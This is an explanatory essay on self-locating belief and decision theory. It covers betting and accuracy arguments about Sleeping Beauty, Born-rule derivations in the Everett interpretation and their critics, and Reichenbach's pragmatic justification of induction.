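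Conitzer proves that a causal thirder always maximizes her expected total in an additive game, as judged before the game begins (*ex ante*). From Sunday's standpoint, each possible awakening contributes to the expected total in proportion to the probability of the coin result that leads to it. With a fair coin, Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails each have a weight of 1/2. A thirder gives each of them a credence of 1/3. Each credence is two thirds of the Sunday weight, so she ranks her options in the same way.

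A causal halfer can choose the option with the lower expected total. Suppose Beauty gets 3 for pressing Left after heads, 2 for each time she presses Right after tails, and nothing otherwise. A halfer expects 1/2 × 3 from Left and 1/2 × 2 from Right, so she presses Left. Before the experiment, the expected total from this policy is 3/2. Always pressing Right would raise it to 2, because she would collect twice after tails. A thirder expects 1 from Left and 4/3 from Right, so she presses Right.

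An evidential halfer would get this game right, but she fails in another. Suppose a coin can land heads, tails or on its edge, each with probability 1/3. Beauty wakes once in a red room after heads, once in a blue room after tails, and once in each room if the coin lands on its edge. Left pays 3 after heads or tails, and Right pays 2 on each awakening after an edge.

If she wakes in the red room, she has credence 1/2 in heads and 1/2 in edge. Pressing Right is evidence that she also presses it in the blue room, so she values Right at 1/2 × 4 and Left at 1/2 × 3. The same reasoning leads her to press Right in the blue room. Her ex ante expected total is therefore 4/3, whereas it would have been 2 if she had always pressed Left.

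Conitzer thinks these results show that being a thirder has some merit, but that they surely do not settle the matter. Another natural class of games might favour halfers, though Conitzer doubts it would be as compelling. A halfer could also say that once Beauty is awake, she should do what is best given her present beliefs, even if she would have planned something else on Sunday.

If Beauty cared only about the next few minutes and got chocolate straight after each choice, her other awakenings would be irrelevant to her, and her choices should match her beliefs. But a game this simple may be no more help than the original puzzle in working out what she ought to believe. Conitzer suggests that the best one can hope for is to collect many small pieces of evidence that gradually favour one side.

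### Good plans for forgetful agents

In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study how credences and decision rules combine when people forget. They compare the plan that is best when chosen in advance with two ways of choosing in the moment. One combines causal decision theory with a general form of the thirder's view, and the other combines evidential decision theory with a general form of double halving. They relate all three to maximizing a polynomial.

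The game with three awakenings and no coin shows what such a polynomial looks like. Suppose Beauty may randomize, and presses Right with probability q each time she wakes. Her expected payment in dollars is

200 + 300q − 1,200q² + 800q³

and it is highest when q is about 0.15, where it comes to about $221. If Beauty expects to follow this plan on the other days, a causal decision theorist is indifferent between Left and Right now, so she has no reason to depart from it. But if she expects always to press Right, she has no reason to depart from that either. On a graph of the polynomial, always pressing Right is a low hilltop at the edge, from which every small step leads down. Causal reasoning can keep her on whichever hilltop she expects to be on, and getting to the higher one requires her to compare whole plans.

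*Imperfect-Recall Games*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, treats a well-known puzzle about a forgetful driver alongside problems about teams. A forgetful person is in much the same position as a team whose members share a goal but can't communicate.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether changing an agent's self-locating beliefs could make causal decision theory (CDT) recommend the best plan. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might work by simulating the agent. An agent who can't tell whether she is the simulation may then have a causal reason to take only the blue box, because doing so could cause the predictor to fill it.

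If she cares only about the money the real agent gets, a credence of about one in a thousand that she is the simulation is enough to justify taking one box, because doing so gains £1,000,000 if she is simulated and loses £1,000 if she is real. This credence could be reasonable if predictors do use simulations. But if she adopts it only because it will get her the million, she is choosing a belief for its results, like a Beauty who decides to believe the coin is biased the opposite way.

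### Scoring the sleeper's accuracy

Money does not settle what Beauty's credence should be, but perhaps accuracy could. Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton suggested in 2005 that we grade her credence with the Brier score. Let x be her credence in heads, the only claim we score. On each awakening, her inaccuracy is (1 − x)² if the coin landed heads and x² if it landed tails. Tails leads to two awakenings, and we can either add their scores or average them.

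If we add them, her expected inaccuracy is

1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × 2x²

which is lowest at x = 1/3. A thirder scores about 0.33 and a halfer 0.375. If we average them, it is

1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × x²

which is lowest at x = 1/2. A halfer now scores 0.25 and a thirder about 0.28.

Briggs argues that the choice again depends on one's decision theory. Being accurate on Monday does not cause Beauty to be accurate on Tuesday, so a causal decision theorist should give every awakening the same weight and minimize total inaccuracy. For an evidential decision theorist, Beauty's accuracy now is evidence that she is equally accurate on the other day. Adding the scores would then count tails too heavily, so she should minimize average inaccuracy. Schwarz suggests that the answer to a related puzzle might depend on whether to assess plans for changing one's mind causally or evidentially.

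A thirder need not accept that averaging the scores is fair to her, because it counts each awakening after tails only half as much as the one after heads. If a causal thirder wanted the best average score, she would announce 1/2 while still believing 1/3, just as the bettor in the forgery example refuses bets on heads without thinking heads unlikely. Similarly, an evidential halfer who wanted the best total score would announce 1/3 while still believing 1/2. Each side can say that, under the other's measure, Beauty scores best by reporting something she doesn't believe.

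### Do the credences only express what one cares about?

The choice between adding and averaging seems to be a choice about what matters rather than a discovery about the coin. *Against Self-Location* (Adlam, 2024) argues that one kind of self-locating credence can only express such a choice.

Someone who wakes without an alarm may wonder what time it is. Adlam calls this uncertainty superficially self-locating, because it is also uncertainty about what the world is like. The person could have slept for a longer or shorter time, and facts about her body and habits bear on how long she slept. The uncertainty is *pure* if the person could know every fact about the world and still not know who or when she is. In an example from Elga, the villain Dr Evil learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him in exactly the same state of mind. He can't tell whether he is the original or the duplicate,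 and no physical process placed "him" in one body instead of the other.

Adlam adapts an example from the philosopher David Albert to show how such credences guide bets. Suppose scientists make five copies of a sleeping woman and assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. For a year they feed each copy in proportion to her number, so the copies end up with very different masses. When the copies wake, each bets on her number before she can notice her size.

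If the copies want the largest total winnings, they should all bet on 1, because that bet wins for two of them. If they instead care about each copy's winnings in proportion to her mass, and mass is roughly proportional to food, they should all bet on 10, because the copy with that number has about 10/18 of the total mass. Copies with the first goal act as if each were equally likely to be any of the five, while copies with the second act as if they were more likely to be a heavy one, even though the two groups need not disagree about any fact.

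The gambler and her companion both want money, but with an ordinary coin they still have to watch it land to find out whose credence earns more. For the copies, choosing a goal determines which credences serve it best, so no experiment remains to be done. Repeating the copying and following one woman through many rounds wouldn't help, because her history would then identify her, and what number she had would be an ordinary question. Adlam compares these credences to a "caring measure", a term Hilary Greaves introduced for branching quantum worlds. The same applies to accuracy, since we have to decide whose true beliefs count before we can say which credences produce the most of them.

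A critic could object that the copies may have real credences as well as goals, and that Adlam has described only their as-if credences. Adlam accepts the distinction but points out that it makes it harder to argue from successful bets to what the copies ought to believe. The critic would then have to rely on other principles, such as giving equal credence to being each of several indistinguishable people. Adlam denies that rationality requires this, partly because a similar principle for ordinary uncertainty gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities.

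Sleeping Beauty is a mixed case, because the coin could have landed either way, but which day it is after tails is a purely self-locating question. Adlam mostly leaves such cases aside, but suggests that double halfers have the right answer. Beauty would keep her credence of 1/2 in heads and could divide her credence in tails between Monday and Tuesday as she liked. Elga's argument would then fail at its first step, which requires her to divide it equally.

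*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an online essay about evidential decision theory ("EDT"), agrees that bets don't determine these credences but does not conclude that the credences only express goals. It rejects what it calls "pragmatism", the view that beliefs are reasonable if and only if one uses them to make choices that meet the standards of decision theory. It argues that there are independent epistemic reasons for views like the thirder's, and that an evidential decision theorist may accept these views even though they seem to lead to bad bets. According to the essay, there is no apparent reason why her way of forming beliefs should depend on her theory of choice.

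The essay also points out that a person may be able to commit herself to a policy. Everyone agrees that on Sunday Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2, and halfers and thirders of both kinds can calculate then that she should pay at most 33⅓ cents for each ticket. If she can bind herself to that price before she falls asleep, her credence when she wakes will not affect what she pays. If she can't, an evidential thirder will turn down tickets at 25 cents that would have made her money on average. According to the essay, missing that profit gives her no reason to change her mind about the coin.

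## Can rules for betting support a theory on which every outcome happens?

On one account of quantum mechanics, something like being copied happens to all of us many times a second. The American physicist Hugh Everett proposed this account in 1957, and people now call it the *Everett interpretation* or the *many-worlds interpretation*. On this account, when a quantum experiment could turn out in several ways, it turns out in all of them, and a different version of the experimenter sees each result.

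Physicists test quantum mechanics mainly by the probabilities it gives, so defenders of Everett's interpretation have to explain what a probability is if every outcome happens. Several have tried to do this by asking how a rational person would bet.

### Every result, with a weight

Quantum mechanics gives each possible result of an experiment a number called its *amplitude*, which can be negative. The square of the amplitude's size is the result's *Born weight*. According to the *Born rule*, this weight is the probability of getting that result. Experiments have confirmed some consequences of the rule to 13 decimal places.

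Amplitudes don't seem to measure mere ignorance. Suppose an atom can reach a spot on a screen through either of two slits, with an amplitude of 0.1 through one and −0.1 through the other. If only one slit is open, the probability that it arrives there is 0.01. If both are open, the amplitudes add up to 0 and it never arrives there. If the atom went through one slit or the other and we just didn't know which, opening a second slit could not make its arrival less likely. In *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, Wallace (2026) uses this effect, called *interference*, to argue that amplitudes describe something real.

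Suppose a physicist watches a device that flashes red or green depending on the state of an atom. The amplitude is √(1/3) for red and √(2/3) for green, so the Born weights are 1/3 and 2/3. If we apply the equations of quantum mechanics to the device and the physicist as well as the atom, they end in a combination of two states. In one she has seen the device flash red, and in the other she has seen it flash green. Textbooks often add that a measurement makes one of these states disappear, which physicists call *collapse*. Everett left collapse out. The two states soon stop affecting each other, through a process called *decoherence*, and each then looks like an ordinary world, called a *branch*, to the people in it.

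It makes no sense to ask exactly how many branches there are. Wallace points out that a description with 100 branches can be refined into one with 10,000, and there is no sharp point at which the refining has to stop. Born weights avoid this problem because when a branch splits, the weights of its parts add up to the weight of the whole.

In *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, Greaves (2007) separates two problems. The *practical problem* is how to act if the theory is true. If the physicist must choose between a disaster after red and a disaster after green, one branch will have a disaster and the other won't, whichever she chooses, so why should she prefer either? The *epistemic problem*, which others call the evidential problem, is why our observations support the theory at all. The theory implies that each possible series of flashes is seen by someone, so it seems to fit anything we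 might see.

### Betting by the weights

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that a rational person who believes Everett's theory must bet as if the Born weights were probabilities. Wallace defended the argument in *Everettian Rationality* and later turned it into a formal theorem.

In the simplest case, the red and green branches each have a weight of 1/2. Suppose one ticket pays the physicist a dollar in the red branch and another pays her a dollar in the green branch. After the payment, a machine erases every trace of which colour the device flashed. The two tickets then lead to the same physical situation, with a dollar in one branch of weight 1/2 and no dollar in the other. If she cares only about the situation that results, she must value the tickets equally. Together they bring her a dollar in every branch, so if each cent is worth the same to her, each ticket is worth 50 cents.

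Suppose the weights are again 1/3 for red and 2/3 for green, but after a green flash another device tosses a quantum coin, with equal weights for heads and tails, and nobody cares how it lands. The green branch then splits in two, so there are three branches with a weight of 1/3 each. By the same symmetry as before, a ticket that pays in only one of the three is worth 33⅓ cents. A ticket on green pays in two of them, so it is worth 66⅔ cents. Since nobody cares about the coin, the ticket must be worth the same without it.

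The argument uses the squares of the amplitudes when the green branch splits. Its amplitude of √(2/3) divides into two amplitudes of √(1/3), each more than half the original, because the equations preserve the sum of the squares and not the sum of the amplitudes. The same method works for any weights that are fractions. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, one can divide the branches into seven and three equal parts. For other weights, we need only assume that a tiny change in weight never makes a large difference to what a ticket is worth.

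The formal version is in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009). Besides the usual requirement that the agent can rank her options consistently, three axioms carry most of the load:

- *State supervenience*: her preferences between acts depend only on the physical situations they produce.
- *Branching indifference*: she doesn't care whether a branch splits if the split makes no difference to anything she values.
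- *Diachronic consistency*: if all her later selves will prefer one way of continuing to another, she prefers it now.

These axioms rule out the natural idea that every branch should count equally. Someone who counts branches would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 on red, but only 33⅓ cents if she knew that a coin toss would split the green branch in two. Stray particles are always splitting branches, and there is no fact about how many result, so she could never settle on a price.

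That is a good reason not to count branches, but it is less clear that everybody must be indifferent to branching. A person who thinks it is better for more people to be happy may want a happy branch to split. This preference would be very hard to act on, but that need not make it irrational. In *Chance in the Everett interpretation*, Saunders (2016) notes that critics have thought the axiom of branching indifference particularly vulnerable. He suggests that it is easier to defend if the physicist can be uncertain about which later person she will be, because she then has no reason to care which of several equally fortunate people that is.

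The philosopher Huw Price objects more generally that a branching world gives people something new to care about, which is how outcomes are distributed across the branches. The physicist might care most about whichever of her successors is worst off, as a parent dividing money among children might care most about the worst-off child. Giving the worst outcome that much weight would look like extreme caution in a single world, but if all her successors will exist, it looks more like fairness and is harder to call irrational.

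The argument may also be circular, a worry that *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) traces to earlier work by the philosopher David Baker. Decoherence never separates branches perfectly. We ignore the remaining interference because its weight is tiny, but that justifies ignoring it only if weights already measure how much things matter.

### What the weights measure

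Suppose the axioms are right, and the physicist should pay up to 66⅔ cents for a ticket on green. She knows that both colours will appear, so this number can't measure her doubt about whether there will be a green flash. Saunders and Wallace have argued that she can still be uncertain about which colour *she* will see. Greaves suggested in 2004 that no uncertainty is needed and that the weights can measure how much she cares about each of her successors (a *caring measure*). If she cares about them in proportion to their weights, she would think it fair to take $2 from the successor who sees red to give $1 to the one who sees green.

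This seems hard on the successor who sees red, who will be just as real and will miss the money just as much. But the bettor has to weigh her successors' interests somehow when they conflict, and if Deutsch and Wallace are right, only one way of doing so is rational.

A caring measure may solve the practical problem, but it seems to have nothing to do with the epistemic one, because how much the physicist cares about her successors is not evidence of whether she has any.

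### Does a green flash support the theory?

Suppose she has a credence of 1/2 in Everett's theory, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and 1/2 in a rival theory on which there is only one world and each colour has a chance of 1/2. She then sees green.

If the first theory were an ordinary theory of chance, with a 2/3 chance of green, conditionalization would raise her credence in it to 4/7, or about 0.57. A red flash would have lowered it to 0.4. But Everett's theory implies that a green flash is certain to happen in some branch, so she might reason that the theory gave it a probability of 1. Her credence in the theory would then rise to 2/3. By the same reasoning, it would have risen to 2/3 if she had seen red. After ten flashes of any colours, she would be more than 99.9 percent sure of Everett's theory.

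Greaves calls this rule *Naive Conditionalization* and takes the result to show that the rule is wrong. The rule would be a problem for everybody, since anyone who gave Everett's theory even a small credence would soon have to accept the theory.

Greaves's alternative is *Extended Conditionalization*, which uses Born weights wherever one would ordinarily use chances. The physicist's credence then becomes 4/7 after green and 0.4 after red, as it would with an ordinary theory of chance. If this is the right way to update, the experiments that support other versions of quantum mechanics support Everett's version equally well.

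Greaves defends it by adapting the usual arguments for conditionalization. The physicist has to choose a plan before the flash, and a green flash in a single world looks the same to her as a green flash in a branch, so she can't plan to respond to them differently. If she already bets by the weights, then a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against any other plan. One can also compare plans by their expected accuracy, counting each successor's score in proportion to the weight of her branch. For the physicist's credences in the two theories, the expected Brier scores are about

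- 0.49 for Extended Conditionalization;
- 0.50 for never changing her mind;
- 0.56 for Naive Conditionalization.

But which plan is best depends on how we count the successors. If we add up the unweighted scores of everyone who sees a flash, Everett's theory contributes two full scores where the rival theory contributes one, and Naive Conditionalization is the best plan. If we instead take a plain average of the red and green successors' scores, the best plan is never to change her mind. This is much like the choice between adding and averaging the scores for Sleeping Beauty's awakenings.

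Greaves would not be surprised by this, since she explicitly assumes that the practical problem has been solved in Deutsch and Wallace's way and asks what follows for the epistemic problem. The conclusion is still striking, because it means that someone who accepts the betting rule can't object to the updating rule on the grounds that it uses the weights.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that much of our evidence for quantum mechanics comes from experiments done before we were born. He asked why my beliefs now should depend on how much somebody would have cared, before the experiment, about the branch I turned out to be on. Greaves replies that after a branch has split, but before a person has looked at the result, she is uncertain about which branch she is on. One can then apply the symmetry argument directly to her credences, without imagining a predecessor. The arguments from planning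 serve as a check that what she should believe after the flash agrees with what she would have wanted, before the flash, for her later self to believe.

### Learning the weights from experience

In 2010 Greaves and the philosopher Wayne Myrvold made the argument more general. They proved a representation theorem from axioms that, as Saunders explains, don't mention quantum mechanics or rely on any notion of probability or uncertainty. The axioms apply in the same way whether or not the world branches.

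Their approach works for someone who repeats an experiment many times and doesn't care about the order of the results. Her preferences then make her act as if each result had a fixed but unknown weight, which she gradually learns. Suppose the physicist starts by treating all possible weights for green alike, and 67 of the first 100 flashes are green. The standard formula adds one to the number of green flashes and two to the total, so she should now pay up to 68/102 of a dollar, or 66⅔ cents, for a ticket on green.

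This is the price that Deutsch and Wallace recommend, but she has reached it without their theorem. In 2014 the philosophers Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault argued that the theorem can't make Everett's theory testable. According to the theorem, a believer should bet on green at 2/3 because of the amplitudes. If only half of a long series of flashes were green, the theorem would give her no reason to doubt Everett's theory, which implies that some successor was bound to see such a series. Greaves and Myrvold's approach does take the frequencies into account, but it then seems to make the theorem redundant. James Read and Eleanor March have since taken up this dispute.

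Someone who uses Extended Conditionalization can count evidence against Everett's theory. If 50 of 100 flashes were green, the physicist's credence in the theory would fall from 1/2 to about 0.003, because Everett's theory gives such series a much lower weight than the chance the rival theory gives them. But this treats a low weight as if it were a low probability, which the betting theorem alone doesn't justify.

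The theorem may still have some use. After 100 flashes, the physicist knows what to pay for a ticket on this device, but to price a ticket on one that nobody has built yet, she needs a rule connecting amplitudes to prices. The theorem provides one, although a long record of experiments with different amplitudes might have suggested the same rule.

### Adlam's objection

Adlam (2015), in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*, asks what these theorems would show about truth even if they were all correct. The main objection has three steps:

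1. The theorems show at most that it is rational to act *as if* one's credences followed the Born weights. Unless behaviourism is true, it doesn't follow that one should have those credences.
2. Even if one should have them, and should update by Extended Conditionalization, the proofs don't show that this is *because* doing so is a good way of forming true beliefs.
3. In science, we want rational beliefs only as a means to true ones, so the theorems don't show that our experiments support Everett's theory.

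Adlam argues that the second step matters here because branches differ from possible worlds, so we can't assume, as we ordinarily do, that sensible updating will bring us closer to the truth. If there is only one world and the physicist sees a green flash, she can forget the possible world in which the flash was red, because that world was never real. But if Everett's theory is true, the red branch is as real as her own. Forgetting it may be a good rule if she cares only about what happens to her from now on, but she is trying to find out whether a theory about *all* the branches is true.

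The numbers have a similar problem. To use Extended Conditionalization, the physicist multiplies her credence of 1/2 in Everett's theory by the weight of 2/3 for green. The credence measures her doubt about what the world is like, but the weight, if Greaves is right, measures how much she cares about a successor. We normally think it irrational for someone's credence in a theory to depend on how much she cares about the people in it.

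Greaves can reply that the caring measure isn't a matter of taste, because the axioms fix it at the Born weights. A physicist's dislike of her green successor therefore couldn't change her evidence. This reply removes the worst of the irrationality, but it doesn't explain why the weights that are right for dividing money among successors should also be right for judging theories.

Adlam also argues more directly that a green flash can't support Everett's theory. If the theory is true, the physicist learns only which branch she is on, and on one view of self-locating belief, learning only where you are should never change your credences about what the world is like. Adlam borrows an example from the philosopher John Leslie to explain why. Someone divides 100 women into a group of 95 and a group of 5 and tosses a coin to decide which group to call "Heads". If you learn that Liz is in the Heads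 group, your credence that it is the larger group should rise from 50 to 95 percent. If you learn only that the Heads group contains some woman, your credence should stay at 50 percent.

For a green flash to be evidence, the physicist has to be like Liz, whom we can pick out before we know which group she is in. But before the flash there is only one physicist, and for each colour she will have successors who see it. If we pick out a successor afterwards as the one who saw green, it is trivially true that she saw green, so that isn't evidence.

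One could hold that learning where you are sometimes matters, but Adlam warns that rules based on this view can go badly wrong. Suppose a man has a credence of 1 percent that a machine is secretly and repeatedly copying his brain. If he counts every copy as another person he might be, then by the time there would be 1,024 copies, his credence that the machine exists should rise to 91 percent, even though he has seen nothing unusual.

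Adlam thinks Extended Conditionalization has the same fault. This objection is less convincing, because the parts of a branch share its weight, so splitting alone doesn't raise the credence in Everett's theory. Adlam answers that dividing the weight this way treats the physicist's successors as distinct people even before the flash. Saunders and Wallace defend that view, but Adlam objects that how we choose to talk about persons shouldn't settle whether experiments support a theory of physics.

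The objection is strongest against anyone who hopes that betting rules alone can make the theory credible. Scoring plans by accuracy instead of money leaves the same gap, because we need the weights to say which plan has the best results. Adlam has further doubts about replacing money with accuracy, because real decisions usually involve both. Adlam also treats Everett's theory as one of many hypotheses that disturb our relation to our evidence.

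### Is ordinary chance any better off?

Some defenders reply that this asks too much. The philosopher David Papineau argues that nobody has a satisfactory explanation of why ordinary chances should guide our beliefs, so Everett's theory is no worse off. In a single world with a 2/3 chance of green, a thousand red flashes in a row are possible too, and we simply assume we won't see anything like that.

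Adlam grants that we can't say what chances are, but thinks we know how they should guide our beliefs. If you know that the chance of a green flash is 2/3, and nothing else that bears on the matter, your credence in green should be 2/3. David Lewis called this the *Principal Principle*. Many philosophers regard it as part of what "chance" means, so a theory that posits chances already implies how they bear on our beliefs. Amplitudes, by contrast, describe the physical state of the world, so it is a substantial further claim that their squares should guide anyone's beliefs.

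A definition isn't enough to establish that ordinary chance exists either. Defining chance as a physical quantity that ought to guide credences doesn't show that there is any such quantity. Adlam accepts this, and says that theories of chance are incomplete until somebody explains what in the world fits the definition. But if there is only one world, something could at least fit it and be responsible for the fact that we saw one series of flashes rather than another. In Everett's theory nothing could be responsible for that, since every series occurs.

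Saunders thinks branch weight is the quantity we were looking for. Physicists discovered that the temperature of a gas depends on the motion of its particles because that motion does everything we expected temperature to do. Saunders argues that chance likewise turns out to be branching, because the weights do everything we expected chances to do. We estimate chances from frequencies, use them to set our credences, and are uncertain about chancy events before they happen.

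This identification also explains some facts about chance that other theories take for granted. For example, no instrument can measure the chance of a single event with certainty. Saunders proves this for Born weights, for any device that obeys the equations of quantum mechanics. Two atoms can have nearly identical states but slightly different weights, and a perfect meter would have to give clearly different readings for them. This is impossible because the equations never make two states easier to tell apart. A device can instead repeat the experiment many times, and the branches in which the frequency of green is close to its weight will then together have nearly all the weight.

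We also expect only one of several incompatible results to happen. On Everett's theory, they all happen in the world as a whole, but Saunders points out that only one happens in each branch, so nobody sees both colours at once.

If Saunders is right, the epistemic problem is no longer special to Everett, because observing high-weight results is just observing what was likely to happen. But the comparison with temperature assumes that the weights fill the whole role of chance, which Adlam denies. Nobody disputes that the weights can guide bets, at least if Deutsch and Wallace's axioms are correct. Calling them chances doesn't settle the open question of whether we can also use them to judge which theories are true.

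Wallace suggests that philosophers who would reject Everett's account on philosophical grounds have too much confidence in analytic philosophy. We don't usually reject successful physics because it conflicts with our views about metaphysics or knowledge, and Wallace argues that no rival to Everett's account reproduces more than a small part of what quantum mechanics predicts.

This is a fair reply to people who find many worlds too strange to believe. It works less well against Adlam, who asks whether there would be any evidence for quantum mechanics if Everett were right. We can't dismiss that question by citing the success of quantum mechanics, because Adlam is asking whether the experimental results would count as a success if Everett's theory were true.

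### Why be rational in a world like that?

In *Against Many Worlds* (July 2026), Adlam and Barandes argued that no defence of the Born rule can succeed within Everett's theory. They divide the possible defences into three kinds. One can add the rule as an axiom, deduce it from the rest of the theory and some general principles, or infer it from past experience.

Deutsch and Wallace's argument is deductive, and the trouble comes from its principles of rationality. Suppose the physicist asks why she should follow them. Ordinarily we could say that she will *probably* do better if she does. But the argument is supposed to explain what "probably" means in a branching world, so it can't use the word to justify its principles. Without it, we can say only that some of her successors will follow the principles and prosper, while others will break them and also prosper, and she can't dismiss the second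 group as unlikely. Adlam and Barandes call them "Costanza agents", after a character in the television comedy *Seinfeld* who succeeds by doing the opposite of what seems sensible.

A Dutch book is meant to threaten the bettor with a loss in every branch without mentioning probability, but in an Everettian world that loss is not quite certain. In some branches of very low weight, something bizarre happens, and the bookmaker forgets to collect or turns into a cloud of gas. Wallace has suggested that structures with extremely small amplitudes are too faint to count as real branches. Adlam and Barandes reply that we would then need to know how faint is too faint, and why.

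Some defences of a principle of rationality don't appeal to success, however. One might think that preferring A to B, B to C and C to A is a mistake whatever the consequences, and Deutsch and Wallace could say the same of violating their axioms. This is believable for the requirement to rank one's options consistently, but much less so for branching indifference, which many people would accept only if given a reason.

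Adlam and Barandes have a related complaint about symmetry. A dartboard looks the same if you rotate it, but you can't infer from this where a dart will land unless you know something about the thrower. If she favours the upper left, you should expect the dart there. In their view, symmetries matter to credences only when they are symmetries of the process that selects the result, and Everett's theory has no such process.

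Wallace draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same fact. In a single world, something hidden might always favour red over green, so the symmetry of the two tickets proves little. If both colours occur, there is no selection for a hidden cause to influence, and the symmetry is complete. Greaves doubts that this gives Everett's theory an advantage. The absence of selection does seem to strengthen the symmetry argument as an argument about how to treat one's successors. But it is awkward if the physicist wants to know what to *expect*, because it leaves no selection to have expectations about.

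Adlam and Barandes argue that the physicist can't justify inferring the rule from experience either. Whatever she has seen so far, she will have successors who see every possible continuation. In a single world, the future may or may not resemble the past, but in Everett's theory, they argue, it can't do so for all her successors, and nothing in the theory justifies her expecting to be one of those for whom it does.

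### Adding the probabilities by hand

The remaining option is to add the Born rule as an axiom, which Baxter defends in *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (version dated October 2026). Defenders of collapse theories simply assert that the device will flash green with a probability of 2/3. Baxter thinks a defender of Everett may do the same, and doesn't try to derive probability from rational choice or from the amplitudes.

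Adlam and Barandes asked what such a probability would be a probability *of*, since a green flash is certain to happen somewhere. Baxter answers that it is about which record an observer's later self will see. Each of the physicist's successors has exactly one record, red or green, and the postulate gives red a probability of 1/3 and green a probability of 2/3.

Baxter compares this to dealing four players one ace each. Somebody is certain to get the ace of spades, but each player has only a 1/4 chance of getting it. Baxter admits that the comparison isn't perfect, because the players are four different people before the deal, while the physicist is one person with several futures. Ordinary English has no good way to describe her situation, so Baxter proposes a new pronoun that lets her assign a probability of 2/3 to "we-I will record green".

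Adlam and Barandes also object that branches aren't basic ingredients of the theory, so no axiom can give them new properties. For example, if tables and chairs emerge from chemistry, we can't add an axiom that they are all yellow. Baxter replies that a colour would be a new physical feature, whereas the weights are already in the quantum state and the postulate only adds that they are probabilities.

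The problem about experience looks different given the postulate. Adlam and Barandes say the vast majority of branches don't conform to the Born rule. If we count every possible series of a thousand flashes once, fewer than one in a trillion are between 62 and 72 percent green. But those few series have more than 99.9 percent of the total weight. If weights are probabilities, the physicist should be almost certain that her later self will see one of them, however many others there are.

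Experiments can then support the theory in the usual way. After one green flash, the physicist raises her credence in the theory from 1/2 to 4/7. Greaves recommended the same change, but the physicist no longer needs a caring measure to justify it.

Adlam and Barandes would say that a bare postulate explains nothing. Baxter answers that collapse theories also postulate their probabilities without explaining them. But if we changed the probabilities in a collapse theory, we would expect the world to have a different history, whereas if we changed Baxter's postulate and left the quantum state alone, every branch would still contain exactly the same people with exactly the same records. So it is hard to say what would make one version of the postulate true and another false.

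Even if that can be answered, rational choice no longer supports the theory. Deutsch hoped to explain why the probability of green is 2/3 by showing that a rational person would bet on green at that rate. If Baxter is right, a rational person should bet at that rate because the probability is 2/3.

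## Can it be rational to rely on an assumption without reason to think it true?

Baxter adds a postulate to Everett's theory without trying to derive it. Nearly everyone similarly relies on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that nobody can justify this assumption. We can't prove it by logic, because bread could stop nourishing us tomorrow without contradiction. Nor can we infer it from its past success, because that inference would already rely on it.

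The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, accepted both points but thought it could still be rational to use *induction*, the projection of observed patterns into the future. He compared our situation to that of a gravely ill patient. If the doctor doesn't know whether an operation will save the patient, but knows that nothing else can, the patient should have the operation.

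### Induction as the only chance

Reichenbach defined success as finding the *limit* of a frequency, the value it settles on in the long run. The inductive rule is to take the observed frequency as one's estimate of the limit and to revise it as more observations come in. One can set out the choice as a table:

| | Frequencies settle down | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Use induction | Succeeds eventually | Fails |
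| Use another method | May succeed or fail | Fails |

Induction does at least as well as any other method in both columns, and may do better in the first.

The entry for success follows from the definition of a limit. If the frequency of heads has a limit of 0.5, then for any margin of error there is a toss after which the observed frequency always stays within that margin of 0.5. Anyone who keeps using the observed frequency as their estimate will be that close from then on. But they can't tell when they have reached that toss, and, as with the convergence theorems, it may come very late.

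The second column is less obvious, because a soothsayer might succeed in a world where nothing else is predictable. Reichenbach replied that we would need induction to find out from her record that she was reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* points out that she might still do better than people who apply induction directly to events, even if they could use induction to recognize her success.

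The table gives no reason to think that nature is regular. If two patients will certainly die without an operation, both should have it, even if one has a 5 percent chance of surviving it and the other 95 percent. Similarly, people with credences of 0.01 and 0.99 in stable frequencies should both use induction, and the argument gives neither of them a reason to change their credence. Reichenbach acknowledged this, calling an inductive conclusion a "wager" and writing that a belief in its success is "not justifiable".

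The argument also assumes that there is nothing to lose. Reichenbach advised a fisherman in unexplored waters to cast his net, since otherwise he is certain to catch nothing. The philosopher Marc Lange objects that this assumes casting the net has no downside. If casting takes away 1 unit of utility and a catch adds 10, the fisherman should cast only if his credence in a catch is above 0.1. Similarly, a wrong prediction can do more harm than making no prediction. We would then need a credence that nature is regular, which the argument was supposed to do without.

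### Too many rules

Another problem is that many other rules have the same guarantee. Suppose someone adds 40/n to the observed frequency of heads after n tosses. If half the tosses land heads, she estimates 0.9 after 100 tosses and 0.51 after 4,000, and in the long run she finds the limit too. The gambler could even make a million estimates of 0.7 for the frequency of heads after three tails, whatever she saw, and only then switch to the observed frequency. Reichenbach's argument supports all these rules equally, so it doesn't constrain any prediction a person could make in a lifetime.

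Reichenbach knew about such rules and preferred the plain one because it is simpler and carries the "smallest risk". Salmon, in *On Vindicating Induction*, tried to exclude the others by arguing that they lead to contradictions. Roughly, he required that the estimates for all possible results add up to 1 and not depend on the language used to describe the results. The physicist with the flashing device broke the second requirement when she estimated 68/102 for green. If she had counted light red and dark red as separate results, the same method would have given 68/103.

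But the plain rule can produce contradictions too. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to mean green if observed before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, so the rule supports two incompatible predictions about emeralds first observed after that date. Salmon therefore restricted the descriptions to which the rule applies. This removes the contradiction, but we still need a reason to think that patterns in nature fit "green" rather than "grue", and the table doesn't supply one.

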